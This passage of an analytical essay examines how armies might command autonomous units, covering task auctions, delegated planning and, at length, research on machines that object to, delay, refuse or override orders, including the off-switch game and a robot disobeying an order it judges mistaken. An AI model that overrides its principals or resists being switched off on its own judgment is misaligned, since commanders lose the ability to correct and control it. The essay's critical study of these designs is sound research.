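The claims that survive challenge under this procedure may still be false. If no vehicle has passed since 1 a.m., a mistaken report from the engineers will go uncorrected. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good answer to a challenge, for example whether an engineer's report outweighs a sensor record two hours older.

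Units can agree on the facts and still disagree about the plan. Engineers may want to blow a bridge at 3 a.m. while a supply robot needs it until 4 to deliver ammunition. Toniolo, Norman and Sycara (2011) designed a form of argument for partners with different objectives and norms, in which they exchange information about the commitments in their plans and the rules they must follow. This can reveal that the engineers are able to wait an hour. If they aren't, the commander has to choose between delivering the ammunition and blowing the bridge on time.

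Officers working late at night are unlikely to write their objections in formal logic. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that language models can extract the arguments from ordinary text and put the results back into plain language. It adds that exchanges between parties with strategic aims also need models of deceptive dialogue. An army would need these models because an enemy who gained control of one robot could use it to send false challenges to every good route.

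### Time, bandwidth and attention

All this takes time. On two standard test problems, the algorithm in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* took between one and 45 seconds when the two models had two differences, and between 53 seconds and more than an hour and a half when they had ten. Faster computers help, but the number of possible sets of corrections doubles with each added difference, from 1,024 for ten differences to over a billion for thirty. People also take time to deliberate. If the evacuation in the story takes 40 minutes, a commander who spends two minutes comparing routes has used 5 per cent of that time, which is as much as the limit was meant to protect.

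Radio links limit what a unit can send. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot in a collapsed building, which may do better to follow the expected plan than to explain an unexpected one over a poor connection. In war, transmitting can also give away the vehicle's position. Both methods send much less than the raw data. For example, a one-line message about a wall is far smaller than a night's lidar recording. The order of the questions also matters when the link may fail at any moment, and *Strategies for question selection in argumentative dialogues about plans* studies how to choose which questions to ask.

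Attention may be the scarcest of the three. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues warn in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) that too much communication overloads people and too little leaves them unaware of what is happening. One respondent to McCarthy and colleagues found that chat, email and paper become a distraction in tactical operations. If thirty robots each send three options and an officer spends two minutes on each option, reading them all takes three hours. The options also interact. Five vehicles with three possible routes each have 243 combinations, too many for a staff to compare by hand.

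So it makes little sense to consult every unit about everything. Belesiotis and colleagues offer a usable filter, which is to raise a disagreement only when a plan under discussion depends on it. The supply robot would then report the collapsed wall only if the draft plan used that road. This filter can miss useful information, since the staff may never draft the plan for which the robot's data would have been most useful.

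### Who writes the options

A commander who chooses from a list has given some of the decision to whoever wrote it. In the evacuation story, the chosen route, which is covered, looks like the reasonable compromise because it sits between an open route that is fast but exposed and a steep one that is slow but hidden. The same route would have been the fastest on the list if the software had left out the open route, and the safest if it had left out the steep one.

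The list was also narrow. It contained three ways for one vehicle to drive to the hospital, and none involved sending a medic along or laying smoke across the open ground. The commander could adjust the settings and compare the results, but every result came from the vehicle's own estimates.

A crude risk threshold is enough to narrow the list, even if the machine has no hidden purpose. But some designs take the human's reaction into account. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues write that a robot's planning must consider how its actions influence people's mental states, and even how to "affect/manipulate" them. They mostly mean benign things, such as behaving predictably so that a teammate can follow what the robot is doing. Still, software that can calculate which correction will make a person accept its plan could use the same calculation to get a poor plan accepted.

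Human staffs steer commanders too. An officer who favours one plan can present it alongside two bad ones, though a commander who knows the officer may notice. A commander is less likely to know a machine's tendencies, and every vehicle with the same software will have the same ones.

One remedy is to let people question the list. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes software that lets a person ask why the plan doesn't do something else, then treats the question as a new constraint and plans again. A staff officer could ask why the robot doesn't go through the village. The software would then find the best route through the village, perhaps 38 minutes with 6 per cent risk, and the officer might discover that a 5 per cent risk limit had excluded it. However, this only works for alternatives the officer thinks to ask about.

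The staff can guard against that by sketching its own routes before it opens the robot's list. This takes longer, and in an emergency there may be no time. But the officers would then have at least one option that the software didn't write, and a reason to ask why it wasn't on the robot's list.

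## The case for letting units plan their own part

A commander needs time and a working radio link to compare a robot's routes, and may have neither in battle. Under the third answer, the commander doesn't choose the route. The supply robot receives the commander's intent and its delegation limits, and its software works out the route, speed and departure time. Headquarters may still receive a backbrief, but nobody has to approve each part of the plan. If several vehicles are given the mission, they also divide the work among themselves.

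### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues call this arrangement meaningful human command. They want it to replace meaningful human control, because they find it paradoxical to buy autonomous machines and then supervise them closely. The human would decide what the operation must achieve, why, and at what risk, and the machine would decide how to carry it out, within tested limits. A machine could also delegate parts of its mission to other machines.

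Hepworth and colleagues took the term from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who meant something narrower. Devitt modelled the idea on the advance care directive, in which patients decide beforehand which treatments they will accept. A commander would likewise decide beforehand which actions a weapon may take in a range of situations. Under Hepworth and colleagues' proposal, the commander would decide less in advance, because the machine derives its actions from the commander's purpose.

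The main practical reason for delegating is jamming. *The Autonomous Battlefield*, a *Foreign Affairs* article by Petraeus and Flanagan (2026), reports that operators in Ukraine routinely launch drones knowing they will lose the link within minutes. The mission then depends on how well they programmed the software that takes over. Petraeus, a retired American general, and Flanagan expect whole formations of air, ground and sea machines to fight this way, and predict that a side that waits for human approval will lose. No such formation has fought yet, so the prediction is untested.

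Under this proposal, the commander would have to give the machines a written definition of success, lists of permitted and prohibited actions, boundaries, time limits, conditions for aborting, and instructions for situations the commander didn't foresee. For example, a commander might let the machines strike armoured vehicles inside a corridor but require human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. People would still decide when to escalate and whether a strike serves the political aim, and they could retask or recall the machines whenever the radio worked.

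This means more planning for people before the battle, as Petraeus and Flanagan acknowledge. A lieutenant told to stop tanks in a corridor doesn't need a separate rule about the school. Software needs that rule and one for every other exception a lieutenant would take for granted. Writing thirty rules to avoid comparing three routes saves a staff no work on a single supply run, but it could save a great deal if the same rules then governed forty vehicles for a week.

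The two proposals also differ in how much they delegate. When Petraeus and Flanagan's formation loses contact, it adapts by choosing from authorised actions. The evacuation vehicle that Hepworth and colleagues invented went further, because its software worked out a detour that nobody had programmed and that broke one of its limits. A commander can inspect a list of authorised actions before launch, but not everything that software might derive from a purpose.

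Liikola and Blomvall (2025), military officers writing from a Finnish perspective, want machines to help design the whole operation. Their paper, *Beyond Linear Planning*, proposes planning teams of four people and two AI agents, or three of each. The agents would take on the roles of different planners and keep generating possible enemy moves, including improbable ones. The paper's main example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, when soldiers without insignia occupied the parliament building. More than two weeks later, Western media were still calling them "armed gunmen" and "separatists". Liikola and Blomvall think AI agents might have helped planners see the risk of such an operation beforehand.

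That is conceivable, but they report no experiment. In the War College exercise, neither the students nor the software brought up Taiwan, which is a reason for doubt. Also, most of the agents they describe are planning software, not autonomous units.

### Which principles of mission command fit a machine

Meaningful human command depends on mission command still working when the subordinate is a machine. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, a paper for the Association of the United States Army, Bunker (2020) doubted this, calling mission command "solely meant for human-to-human" command. He assessed which of the Army's seven principles of mission command could apply to a machine, and Hepworth and colleagues later revised his ratings.

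| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within bounds |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

Viher (2020), who reviewed the paper for the Croatian journal *Strategos*, explains that competence and risk acceptance fit a machine because it can reduce them to calculation. Shared understanding, in Viher's account, fits in matters of logic but not of morals. A machine can follow intent and orders and take initiative when the problem has a clear mathematical form, but it does worse than a person as the situation becomes more complex. The supply robot's software could easily process an instruction like "before dawn" but would struggle with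 "without upsetting the village".

Risk acceptance seems a worse fit than either rating suggests. Software can calculate the chance of losing the vehicle on each route, but somebody still has to decide how much risk the ammunition is worth.

The higher ratings from Hepworth and colleagues rest largely on their own fictional evacuation story. The story shows that the roles of commander and machine can fit together in principle, but not what a real vehicle can do. Their rating for shared understanding is especially doubtful, because they point out that researchers have measured it only from the human side and that a machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". A good backbrief would be some evidence that the software had represented the order correctly, but only for the situations the backbrief covered.

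Bunker agrees with Hepworth and colleagues that mutual trust doesn't carry over to autonomous units. In Viher's summary, Bunker regards trust as emotional and built over time through people's shared experience. Hepworth and colleagues add that trust must be reciprocal, and that a vehicle can't trust its commander even if the commander becomes confident that the vehicle is reliable. They think the commander's confidence may be enough, provided the vehicle stays reliable and people keep overseeing it.

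Among people, the subordinate's trust in the commander matters because a lieutenant who expects to be punished when a sensible risk fails will stop taking such risks, and the commander will lose the initiative that mission command is supposed to produce. Software has no career to protect, and the amount of risk it takes can be set directly, so this half of mutual trust may be unnecessary for a machine.

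The commander's half is harder to replace. Shared training and years of acquaintance help a commander predict how a lieutenant will read a vague order. Confidence in a machine comes from its record, which is a good guide only to similar conditions. Michael (2020), a US Air Force major, is more hopeful. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he considers mission command a wise way to employ such weapons and puts trust at its centre. He cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of troops who direct air strikes from the ground. The troops rated drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. People normally pilot such drones remotely, so the survey is weak evidence about trust in a machine's plan.

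Experience can also produce trust for the wrong reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a fault in its reward function gives too much weight to familiar data when the software selects which beacon to follow. The soldiers could easily conclude that the vehicle had bonded with him, treat it like the platoon's dog, and feel closer to it as a result.

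### Dividing tasks by auction

One common way to divide a mission's tasks among a group of vehicles is an auction without money. Each vehicle's software calculates how well the vehicle could do each task and sends the result as a bid. Each task goes to the vehicle with the best bid.

Suppose vehicles A and B must supply two sites, X and Y, with one trip each. Shelling has damaged A's road to X. The damage is in A's records but not on the map at headquarters.

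| Trip | Minutes on headquarters' map | Actual minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A to X | 10 | 40 |
| A to Y | 14 | 14 |
| B to X | 12 | 12 |
| B to Y | 10 | 10 |

Headquarters calculates that sending A to X and B to Y will take 20 minutes of driving in total and that the reverse will take 26, so it chooses the first plan. Because of the damage, that plan actually takes 50 minutes.

The vehicles could hold an auction instead. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, designed one that needs no auctioneer. In their method the highest score wins, so let each trip score 60 minus its length in minutes. With one task per vehicle, the auction goes like this:

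1. Each vehicle's software bids for the task with its highest score. Both bid for Y, A with 46 and B with 50.
2. The vehicles exchange bids by radio.
3. B has the higher bid for Y, so A's software drops Y and bids 20 for X.
4. The vehicles exchange bids again. Each task now has one vehicle, and the auction ends.

A drives to X in 40 minutes and B drives to Y in 10, so the total is again 50. A used its information about the road to bid low for X, but this did not change the result.

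Now suppose that A reports the damage and headquarters assigns the tasks. Headquarters finds that the original plan takes 50 minutes of total travel and the reverse takes 26, so it sends A to Y and B to X. This lengthens B's trip by 2 minutes and shortens A's by 26. The auction produced the slower plan because it awarded Y to the best bidder without considering which trip that would leave for A.

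An army can collect everything in its machines' records without letting them plan. Headquarters saved 24 minutes because it received one report, and it still designed the whole plan itself. When the vehicles designed the plan with the same information, they saved no time. Units' greater knowledge is therefore not enough reason to delegate planning to them without a further argument, for example that the report wouldn't get through in time.

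Delegation would do better in this example if B's trip to Y took 13 minutes, both on the map and in reality. Headquarters would still choose the same plan from its map, and that plan would take 53 minutes. In the auction, B would bid for X and A for Y, and the vehicles would find the 26-minute plan on their own. They could also find it in the original case if they exchanged all four travel times and compared the two plans, as headquarters did. The important difference is between comparing whole plans and awarding one task at a time, and either method can run on a vehicle or at headquarters.

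### Bundles and the 50 per cent guarantee

Vehicles usually have more than one task, and the best order for doing them quickly becomes very hard to calculate. The consensus-based bundle algorithm, also from Choi and colleagues, does not search for a perfect answer. Each vehicle's software builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle, by repeatedly adding whichever task would raise the vehicle's total score most, given the tasks already on the list. The vehicles then exchange their bids.

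A vehicle that is outbid on a task drops it, along with everything it added to its bundle afterwards. Suppose a vehicle first added site X and then bid high for site Z because Z is close to X. If it loses X, Z becomes a long drive and the old bid is too high. The software therefore removes both and rebuilds the rest of the bundle. The exchange goes on until no list changes.

Choi and colleagues prove that this process ends without two vehicles holding the same task, and that its total score is at least half the best possible. The reason is easiest to see when each vehicle takes one task. Each award rules out at most two awards from the best plan, one that needed the same vehicle and one that needed the same task. Neither can score higher than the award that ruled it out, or the auction would have made it first. The best plan can therefore score at most twice as much as the auction. In the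 example, the auction scores 70 and the best plan scores 94, so the auction reaches about 74 per cent of the best score.

The guarantee applies to scores, which may not match what a commander cares about. Suppose A's damaged road to X takes 400 minutes, so A's software scores the trip at zero and doesn't bid. B still wins Y, and because each vehicle makes only one trip, X gets no ammunition. The guarantee still holds, because the total score is 50 out of a possible 94, or 53 per cent.

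It also depends on conditions that are hard to meet in war. A task must not become more valuable to a vehicle because the vehicle has already taken another. Military tasks often break this rule. Clearing mines from a road, for instance, is worth more to a vehicle that will then carry ammunition along it. Messages must also reach every vehicle, directly or through others. If jamming splits the group in two, both halves may send a vehicle to the same site.

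Finally, the bids have to be accurate, or a vehicle can win a task because its information is out of date. Choi and colleagues show that vehicles with inconsistent pictures of the situation will still avoid conflicts, but only in the sense that no two of them take the same task. If two vehicles would use the same road and only one has a record of a collapsed wall there, the other bids higher, wins the task and drives to the wall. A bid is only a number, so the winner never receives the reason for the other vehicle's low bid.

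*Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* (Buckman, How and Choi, 2018) later made the auctions more flexible by extending the bundle algorithm to new tasks that appear while the vehicles are still dividing up the old ones. The vehicles reopen part of the earlier allocation instead of starting again.

Guillet, Grand and colleagues (2025) let participants bid on behalf of others, which allows anything from full decentralisation to full human control. In the two-vehicle example, an officer with A's report could bid 51 for Y on A's behalf. B would then lose Y and take X, and the total would fall to 26 minutes. The officer would have corrected one award without changing the rest of the auction. Guillet and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, and the results from Choi and colleagues also come from numerical experiments, so neither study shows how such an auction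 would work in combat.

### Drone groups in the field

Armies' use of unmanned units in combat has fallen well short of letting them plan their own part. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in what was reportedly the first offensive carried out entirely with unmanned systems. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on the defences, while drones watched and bombed from above. The attack destroyed the positions, and infantry later took the ground. But people did all the coordinating. According to Petraeus and Flanagan, pilots in separate places watched shared video and timed their actions by hand, and the machines did not communicate with one another.

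A *Wall Street Journal* report from September 2025 described a case closer to machines dividing a task, in which Ukrainian troops used software from the company Swarmer to send small groups of drones, typically three, against Russian positions. Soldiers chose the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. People had already fixed the objective, the place, the drones and their weapons, so the group had mostly timing and order left to determine.

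By March 2026, Petraeus and Flanagan counted thousands of drones that could find and strike a target without continuous control, alongside millions that people flew remotely. On both sides, more machines were using onboard programming to continue their missions when jamming cut the link. Petraeus and Flanagan thought that machines able to adapt and coordinate on their own from launch existed "only in fledgling form". In the American Swarm Forge experiment that January, a human operator designated every target. These cases are evidence that small groups can coordinate a strike that people have already designed, but not that a group could design its part of an operation from a statement of purpose.

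Petraeus and Flanagan complained that the United States had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations and that no major command was responsible for writing one. The new Autonomous Warfare Command could write it.

### Machines that direct people

Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke go further in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023). Military writers often compare a team of humans and machines to a centaur, with a human head directing a powerful body. Sparrow and Henschke expect many teams to resemble a minotaur instead, with an artificial head directing human bodies. Computers are improving quickly at analysis and decisions, while robots still struggle with an infantryman's work on broken ground. Armies may therefore find it easier to automate the officer than the soldier. This is mainly a prediction, and Sparrow and Henschke say it raises serious ethical questions.

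Others doubt that machines can lead. According to Viher, Bunker considered putting humans under machines and concluded that AI cannot lead in the human sense. Liikola and Blomvall include "even leaders" among the roles AI agents can fill, but also write that leadership takes empathy and social intelligence, which limits how far AI can replace people. The American cadets mentioned earlier were less willing to deploy under a machine's direction.

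An army could still end up with minotaurs without deciding to. A task auction doesn't require the vehicles to be driverless. If a soldier had been driving vehicle A, the auction would have sent that soldier down the damaged road to X without an order from any officer.

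## The case for letting units object and refuse

A soldier driving vehicle A could stop on the way to X and radio back that shelling had wrecked the road. Under the fourth answer, an autonomous unit could do something similar when an order conflicts with its records or with a rule the army has built into it. Most defenders of this idea are computer scientists who had household robots, rescue vehicles or game characters in mind, so an army would have to adapt their proposals.

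### Objecting, delaying and refusing

Suppose the staff orders the supply robot down the road with the collapsed wall. If the robot may only object, it sends the lidar record and sets off anyway. If it may delay, it sends the same record, waits for an answer, and then follows it. If it may refuse, it can stay put even after the commander repeats the order.

How easily a human can override a robot and proceed anyway depends on whether the robot objects, delays or refuses. Overriding an objection takes no effort, because the robot is already moving. Ending a delay takes one message. A human can end a refusal only if the designers provided a way to do it.

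Jamming blurs the difference between delaying and refusing. A robot that waits for an answer over a dead link never leaves, which is as bad for the platoon as a refusal. An army that lets a unit delay has to set a time limit and decide what the unit does when time runs out. An ammunition truck should perhaps go, while an armed drone should hold its fire.

### From game characters to guide dogs

Alexandra Coman and Héctor Muñoz-Avila introduced the term "rebel agent" in 2014 for characters in computer games. They wanted characters to behave believably when a player orders them to act against their nature, such as by telling an honest character to steal. Their rebel agent may refuse a goal or plan that conflicts with its own motivation. That would be a poor reason for a supply robot to refuse an order to move, since armies buy such robots to carry supplies.

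In *AI Rebel Agents*, Coman and Aha (2018) extended the idea to agents that oppose the goals or plans people assign them, or the behaviour of other agents. The purposes they list for rebellion include safety, ethics and correct execution of a task, which are closer to what a staff would want. They also discuss an agent's ability to construct a sincere or deceptive story to justify its rebellion. A military version would have to exclude deceptive stories, for example by tying every objection to a sensor record that the staff can open.

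Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, starts from the guide dog, which learns to stay put when its owner tells it to walk in front of a car. The dog disobeys the command but serves the owner's safety. Mirsky describes five steps by which a machine could do the same, from a model developed earlier with Peter Stone. For the supply robot, they might look like this:

1. The software holds standing objectives, such as keeping the ambulances' route clear.
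2. It identifies the immediate objective, which is to deliver ammunition before dawn.
3. It infers how the commander means to achieve that, in this case by the main road.
4. It checks whether the inferred plan fits both sets of objectives.
5. If the plan doesn't fit, the software proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command.

The third step goes beyond rejecting single commands. In Mirsky's example, a guide robot could safely take the next turn its owner asks for, but the route later leads to a crossing the owner can't manage. The robot should propose another route right away. A military staff would likewise benefit from hearing a unit's objection during planning, while the route is still easy to change.

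Mirsky also matches kinds of disobedience to levels of machine autonomy. A grammar checker that corrects a mistake without asking is at the bottom of the scale. Near the top, a machine acts freely within constraints, so disobedience means breaking them, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. The evacuation vehicle that Hepworth and colleagues invented broke a constraint when it exceeded its detour limit. Mirsky thinks current technology can't support the deliberation this requires, and recommends starting with fully cooperative settings such as guide robots before moving to harder ones such as law enforcement, and war is surely at least as hard as law enforcement.

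### Five tests for an order

Briggs and Scheutz, in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built a mechanism for rejecting orders, and explaining the rejection, into a robot's control software and demonstrated it in a simple scenario. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, summarise it as a chain of five tests that an order must pass before the robot adopts it as a goal. Here they are with examples for the supply robot:

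1. **Knowledge.** Does the software contain a method for the task? It may have one for driving to the platoon but none for crossing a ford.
2. **Capacity.** Can the robot physically do it? With an almost empty battery, it can't.
3. **Priority and timing.** Can it do the task right now? It may already be carrying a casualty.
4. **Role.** Does its position oblige it to do this for this person? A sergeant from a neighbouring company may have no authority over it.
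5. **Permissibility.** Would the task break a rule? The order might be to carry ammunition under a red cross, for example.

The main benefit of explaining a refusal is that the staff can fix the specific problem, whether by recharging a battery, sending another vehicle or confirming the sergeant's authority. If the unit reported only "unable to comply", the staff would have to guess which of these was needed.

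An army would probably want to change the order of the tests. If the robot explains every failure, an enemy with a captured radio could send it a false order and learn from the reply that its battery is nearly flat. The role test would detect the impostor, but it runs two steps too late to prevent that reply.

The tests also miss the kind of flaw that matters most in planning. Suppose the platoon moved an hour ago and the staff sends the robot to the platoon's old position. The robot has a method, a full battery, no other task, a legitimate commander and a lawful load, so the order passes all five tests and the ammunition goes to an empty field. To detect this error, the robot must compare the order with its purpose, and Mirsky's model adds that comparison.

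In a later paper, *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues concentrate on the fifth test. They consider it critical that robots can reject commands that would violate norms and could harm people, and they treat the wording of the rejection as a separate problem.

### Which refusals a commander may override

Slavkovik and colleagues think it is irresponsible to build a machine that can refuse unless people have the last word in at least some situations. They sort refusals by reason and decide for each reason whether the user may override the refusal. The military examples below illustrate their decisions but do not come from their work.

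| Reason for refusing | Military example | May the user override? |
|---|---|---|
| Task not feasible | Both lanes of the road are blocked | No |
| Unsafe for the user | The vehicle may draw fire onto the commander's own position | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings | The route passes a crowd of refugees at speed | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | The slope may overturn the vehicle | In an emergency |
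| Unethical | The schedule means leaving stranded civilians behind | Yes |
| Antisocial | The short cut crosses a cemetery | Yes |
| Illegal | Soldiers want the robot to haul away looted goods | Yes |
| Inefficient | Another vehicle is already bringing the same load | In an emergency |

A user who overrides an objection about norms must understand that a violation will follow and must accept liability for it. Whether that would settle who is responsible for the result is a separate question.

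The entry for illegal acts is the hardest to accept in an army. Slavkovik and colleagues use the example of a robot taxi whose passenger orders an illegal U-turn, in one version because he needs to reach a hospital. Letting him overrule the taxi seems reasonable. But soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, meaning obviously illegal ones, even if a superior offers to take the blame. A military vehicle that gave way whenever an officer accepted liability would therefore carry out orders that the law requires a soldier to refuse.

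The safety check would stop some of these orders. In Slavkovik and colleagues' design, the machine checks safety before norms, and no user may override a safety objection. It would therefore refuse an order to fire on a crowd, because that would endanger bystanders. But looting need not endanger anyone nearby, and if the software objected only that looting was illegal, the officer could overrule it.

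The ban on overriding a unit's objection about danger to its surroundings is too strict for war. Almost any use of a weapon endangers somebody near the target, and the law permits some attacks that put civilians at risk. The Red Cross wants humans to judge whether an attack is lawful, and giving a machine an absolute veto would take that judgement away from them.

Letting a unit refuse tasks it judges impossible also causes problems. No order can make a machine do the impossible, but its software may misjudge what is possible. If the lidar has registered smoke as a wall, an officer on the road who can see that it is open should be able to send the robot through.

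A military version would need at least three changes. No commander could override a refusal to commit an obvious crime. In doubtful cases, the unit could delay carrying out the order until a higher headquarters or a legal adviser had reviewed it. A commander with better information could overrule any of the unit's judgements about the state of the ground. The difficult part is teaching software to tell obvious crimes from doubtful cases, a distinction lawyers often can't agree on.

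Slavkovik and colleagues describe three ways to decide when a machine should question an order. It can reject everything on a fixed list, run its checks when a threshold is crossed, or learn from experience which orders to check. The fixed list works badly in new situations. But officers can read it before they take the vehicle into the field, and nobody can inspect a learnt habit of refusing in the same way.

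### A planner that breaks off its own plan

In *R-HTN*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) built a planner that checks its plan against a list of directives while carrying it out. Aha works at the US Naval Research Laboratory. The three researchers compare the planner to a guide dog and to a disciplined soldier who refuses an order that would lead to crimes against humanity. They tested it only on simulated agents.

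HTN stands for hierarchical task network, a method that breaks a large task into smaller ones until each is a single action. For a vehicle on a grid, "reach the platoon" becomes "move one square north, then reach the platoon", and so on until the vehicle arrives. A directive is a yes-or-no test of a situation, such as whether the vehicle is inside a forbidden zone. Before each move, the planner goes through these steps:

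1. It tests whether the present situation violates a directive.
2. If not, it predicts the result of the next move and tests that too.
3. If either test finds a violation, it changes the list of tasks and checks again.
4. Otherwise it makes the move, observes the new situation and plans on from there.

In the experiments, the change was to pick the permitted move that ended closest to the destination. Suppose the vehicle is heading for the platoon, four squares east and one north, and the next square east is forbidden. Moving north leaves four squares to go, while moving south or west leaves six, so the vehicle goes north.

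The main test used five simulated drones on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with ten forbidden zones. A simulated user gave each drone a destination and expected it to take a shortest path. The zones could jump to new places at every time step, with a probability between zero and 50 per cent, and the researchers ran 100 trials at each setting. They compared three designs:

| Design | Response to a forbidden zone | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Violations per trial |
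|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Ignores it | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Nonadaptive | Stops and waits for a new command | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | Looks for a way round | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

The obedient drones did badly largely because of the scoring. Each drone began with 38 points and lost one for a normal move, but 20 for a move into, within or out of a forbidden zone. Entering and leaving a zone therefore used 40 points, enough to ground a drone, so drones that avoided the zones were bound to do better. The experiment shows that the planner reliably finds detours, but an army would still have to establish how dangerous its own forbidden zones are.

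The adaptive drones also rarely refused. They mostly went to the destination by a path the user hadn't expected, which is closer to planning their part of a mission than to rejecting an order. Some failed because a zone had settled on the destination, and others because they ran out of points on a detour. The drones that simply stopped reached the fewest destinations, which is a reason not to let a unit halt unless it can also look for another way.

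A second test used the same planner for a game character that collects gold and avoids monsters. The compliant character died in more than half the trials, while the adaptive one never died but abandoned any gold with a monster on it. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call the adaptive character a coward, though it differs from a prudent drone only in its directive. A supply robot with a rule against entering dangerous squares would never get ammunition to a platoon under fire.

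The planner has other limits. If two directives conflict, it picks one arbitrarily. It can't treat a 95 per cent chance of staying out of a zone as good enough. It also looks only one move ahead, so it could enter a dead end and be unable to turn back.

Experiments with human operators give some support to the argument for such a planner. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite work by Gartenberg and others in which operators who controlled several drones often failed to reroute them around airspace that had unexpectedly become restricted. A built-in directive continues to apply when the operator is looking at another screen.

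### Leaving the assigned victim

A forbidden zone is a simple reason to depart from an order. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) considers a harder case, in which a rescue vehicle ordered to fetch one victim passes another on the way. The paper tests five designs in 1,000 simulated scenarios, each with five victims, five hazard zones, and a vehicle that could carry two people. A victim was lost if the vehicle didn't reach them within 45 time units.

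The researchers ran everything twice. In one version, moving into a hazard square took six time units instead of one. In the other it took no extra time, though it still counted as breaking a rule. The results without the extra time show most clearly what each design costs:

| Design | Behaviour | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Follows the order and nothing else | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Also diverts to other victims if its score improves | 63.3% |
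| Deontic | Follows the order but avoids hazards | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Diverts to other victims and avoids hazards | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | The same, but diverts only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time | 81.1% |

The dutiful design also rescued more people than the utilitarian-deontic one, an average of 1.54 against 1.36, even though it turned down some opportunities to help. The scoring formula probably explains this. It gives 50 points for picking up a victim and 100 for delivering one, and subtracts 100 for each death, with further deductions for time and hazards. The software compares the score now with the score just after the pickup, so if the diversion causes the assigned victim to die ten minutes later, the comparison leaves that death out. The experiment therefore gives reason to be wary of short-sighted calculations, but it is weak evidence against weighing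 consequences in general.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues consider the dutiful design the best balance overall. But for a commander who cares only about the assigned victim, the value of disobedience depends on the hazard. When hazards delayed the vehicle, the strictly obedient one rescued the assigned victim in 72.6 per cent of scenarios and the dutiful one in 81.2 per cent. When hazards caused no delay, the obedient vehicle's rescue rate was almost 19 points higher. A rule against entering a minefield is useful while the mines are there, but it leads to deaths if the map is out of date and the vehicle can't question it.

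The dutiful rule would be easy to turn into an order for the supply robot. The robot could pick up a wounded soldier beside the road as long as the ammunition still arrived before dawn.

### When waiting for an answer pays

There is also a mathematical argument for the power to delay. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action but is uncertain how much it would benefit the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to permit it or switch the robot off.

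Suppose the supply robot's software has planned a detour. There is a 70 per cent chance that the detour is worth 10 to the commander and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth minus 20, because it crosses ground that another unit is about to shell. Doing nothing is worth zero.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Waiting for a commander who always decides correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the commander stops the bad detours.

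Waiting is worth six more, and the gain comes entirely from the machine's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that proposing and waiting is the best choice if the human decides rationally and the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

Real commanders make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that errors become rarer as the stakes rise, but the point is easier to see with a constant error rate e. Waiting is then worth 7 − 13e, so asking even a commander who is often wrong beats acting at once, as long as e is below about 46 per cent.

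The result changes when the machine is confident. If the software puts the chance of a good detour at 99 per cent, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting is better only if the commander errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. An overconfident supply robot would wrongly apply the same reasoning to its commander.

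The machine's confidence has to match how often it is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so making the machine as uncertain as possible is not a solution.

The game also leaves out the two main problems of delay in war, which are that waiting can do harm and that the human may not answer. In the first example, if waiting for approval made the platoon worse off by more than six, the robot should go without it. That is another reason to settle likely detours at the backbrief.

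### Orders that only look like mistakes

When a unit delays an order, the human still makes the final decision. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask in *Should Robots be Obedient?* when a machine should depart from an order it has received. In their model, the human knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot can estimate what she wants from her orders so far.

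They define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows the order, and its autonomy advantage as the extra value it produces compared with following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, because it can't do better than its instructions. Always obeying is best if the human never errs, but if she sometimes does and the robot's model of her is correct, the robot produces the most value by disobeying sometimes.

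Suppose a commander's past orders imply that she counts each percentage point of risk to the vehicle as five minutes of delay. Tonight she orders the robot down an open road that takes 30 minutes with a 10 per cent risk. A covered road takes 45 minutes with a 2 per cent risk. By her past standard, the open road counts as 30 + 50 = 80 minutes and the covered road as 45 + 10 = 55. The order looks like a tired officer's mistake, and a robot that took the covered road would save her the equivalent of 25 minutes.

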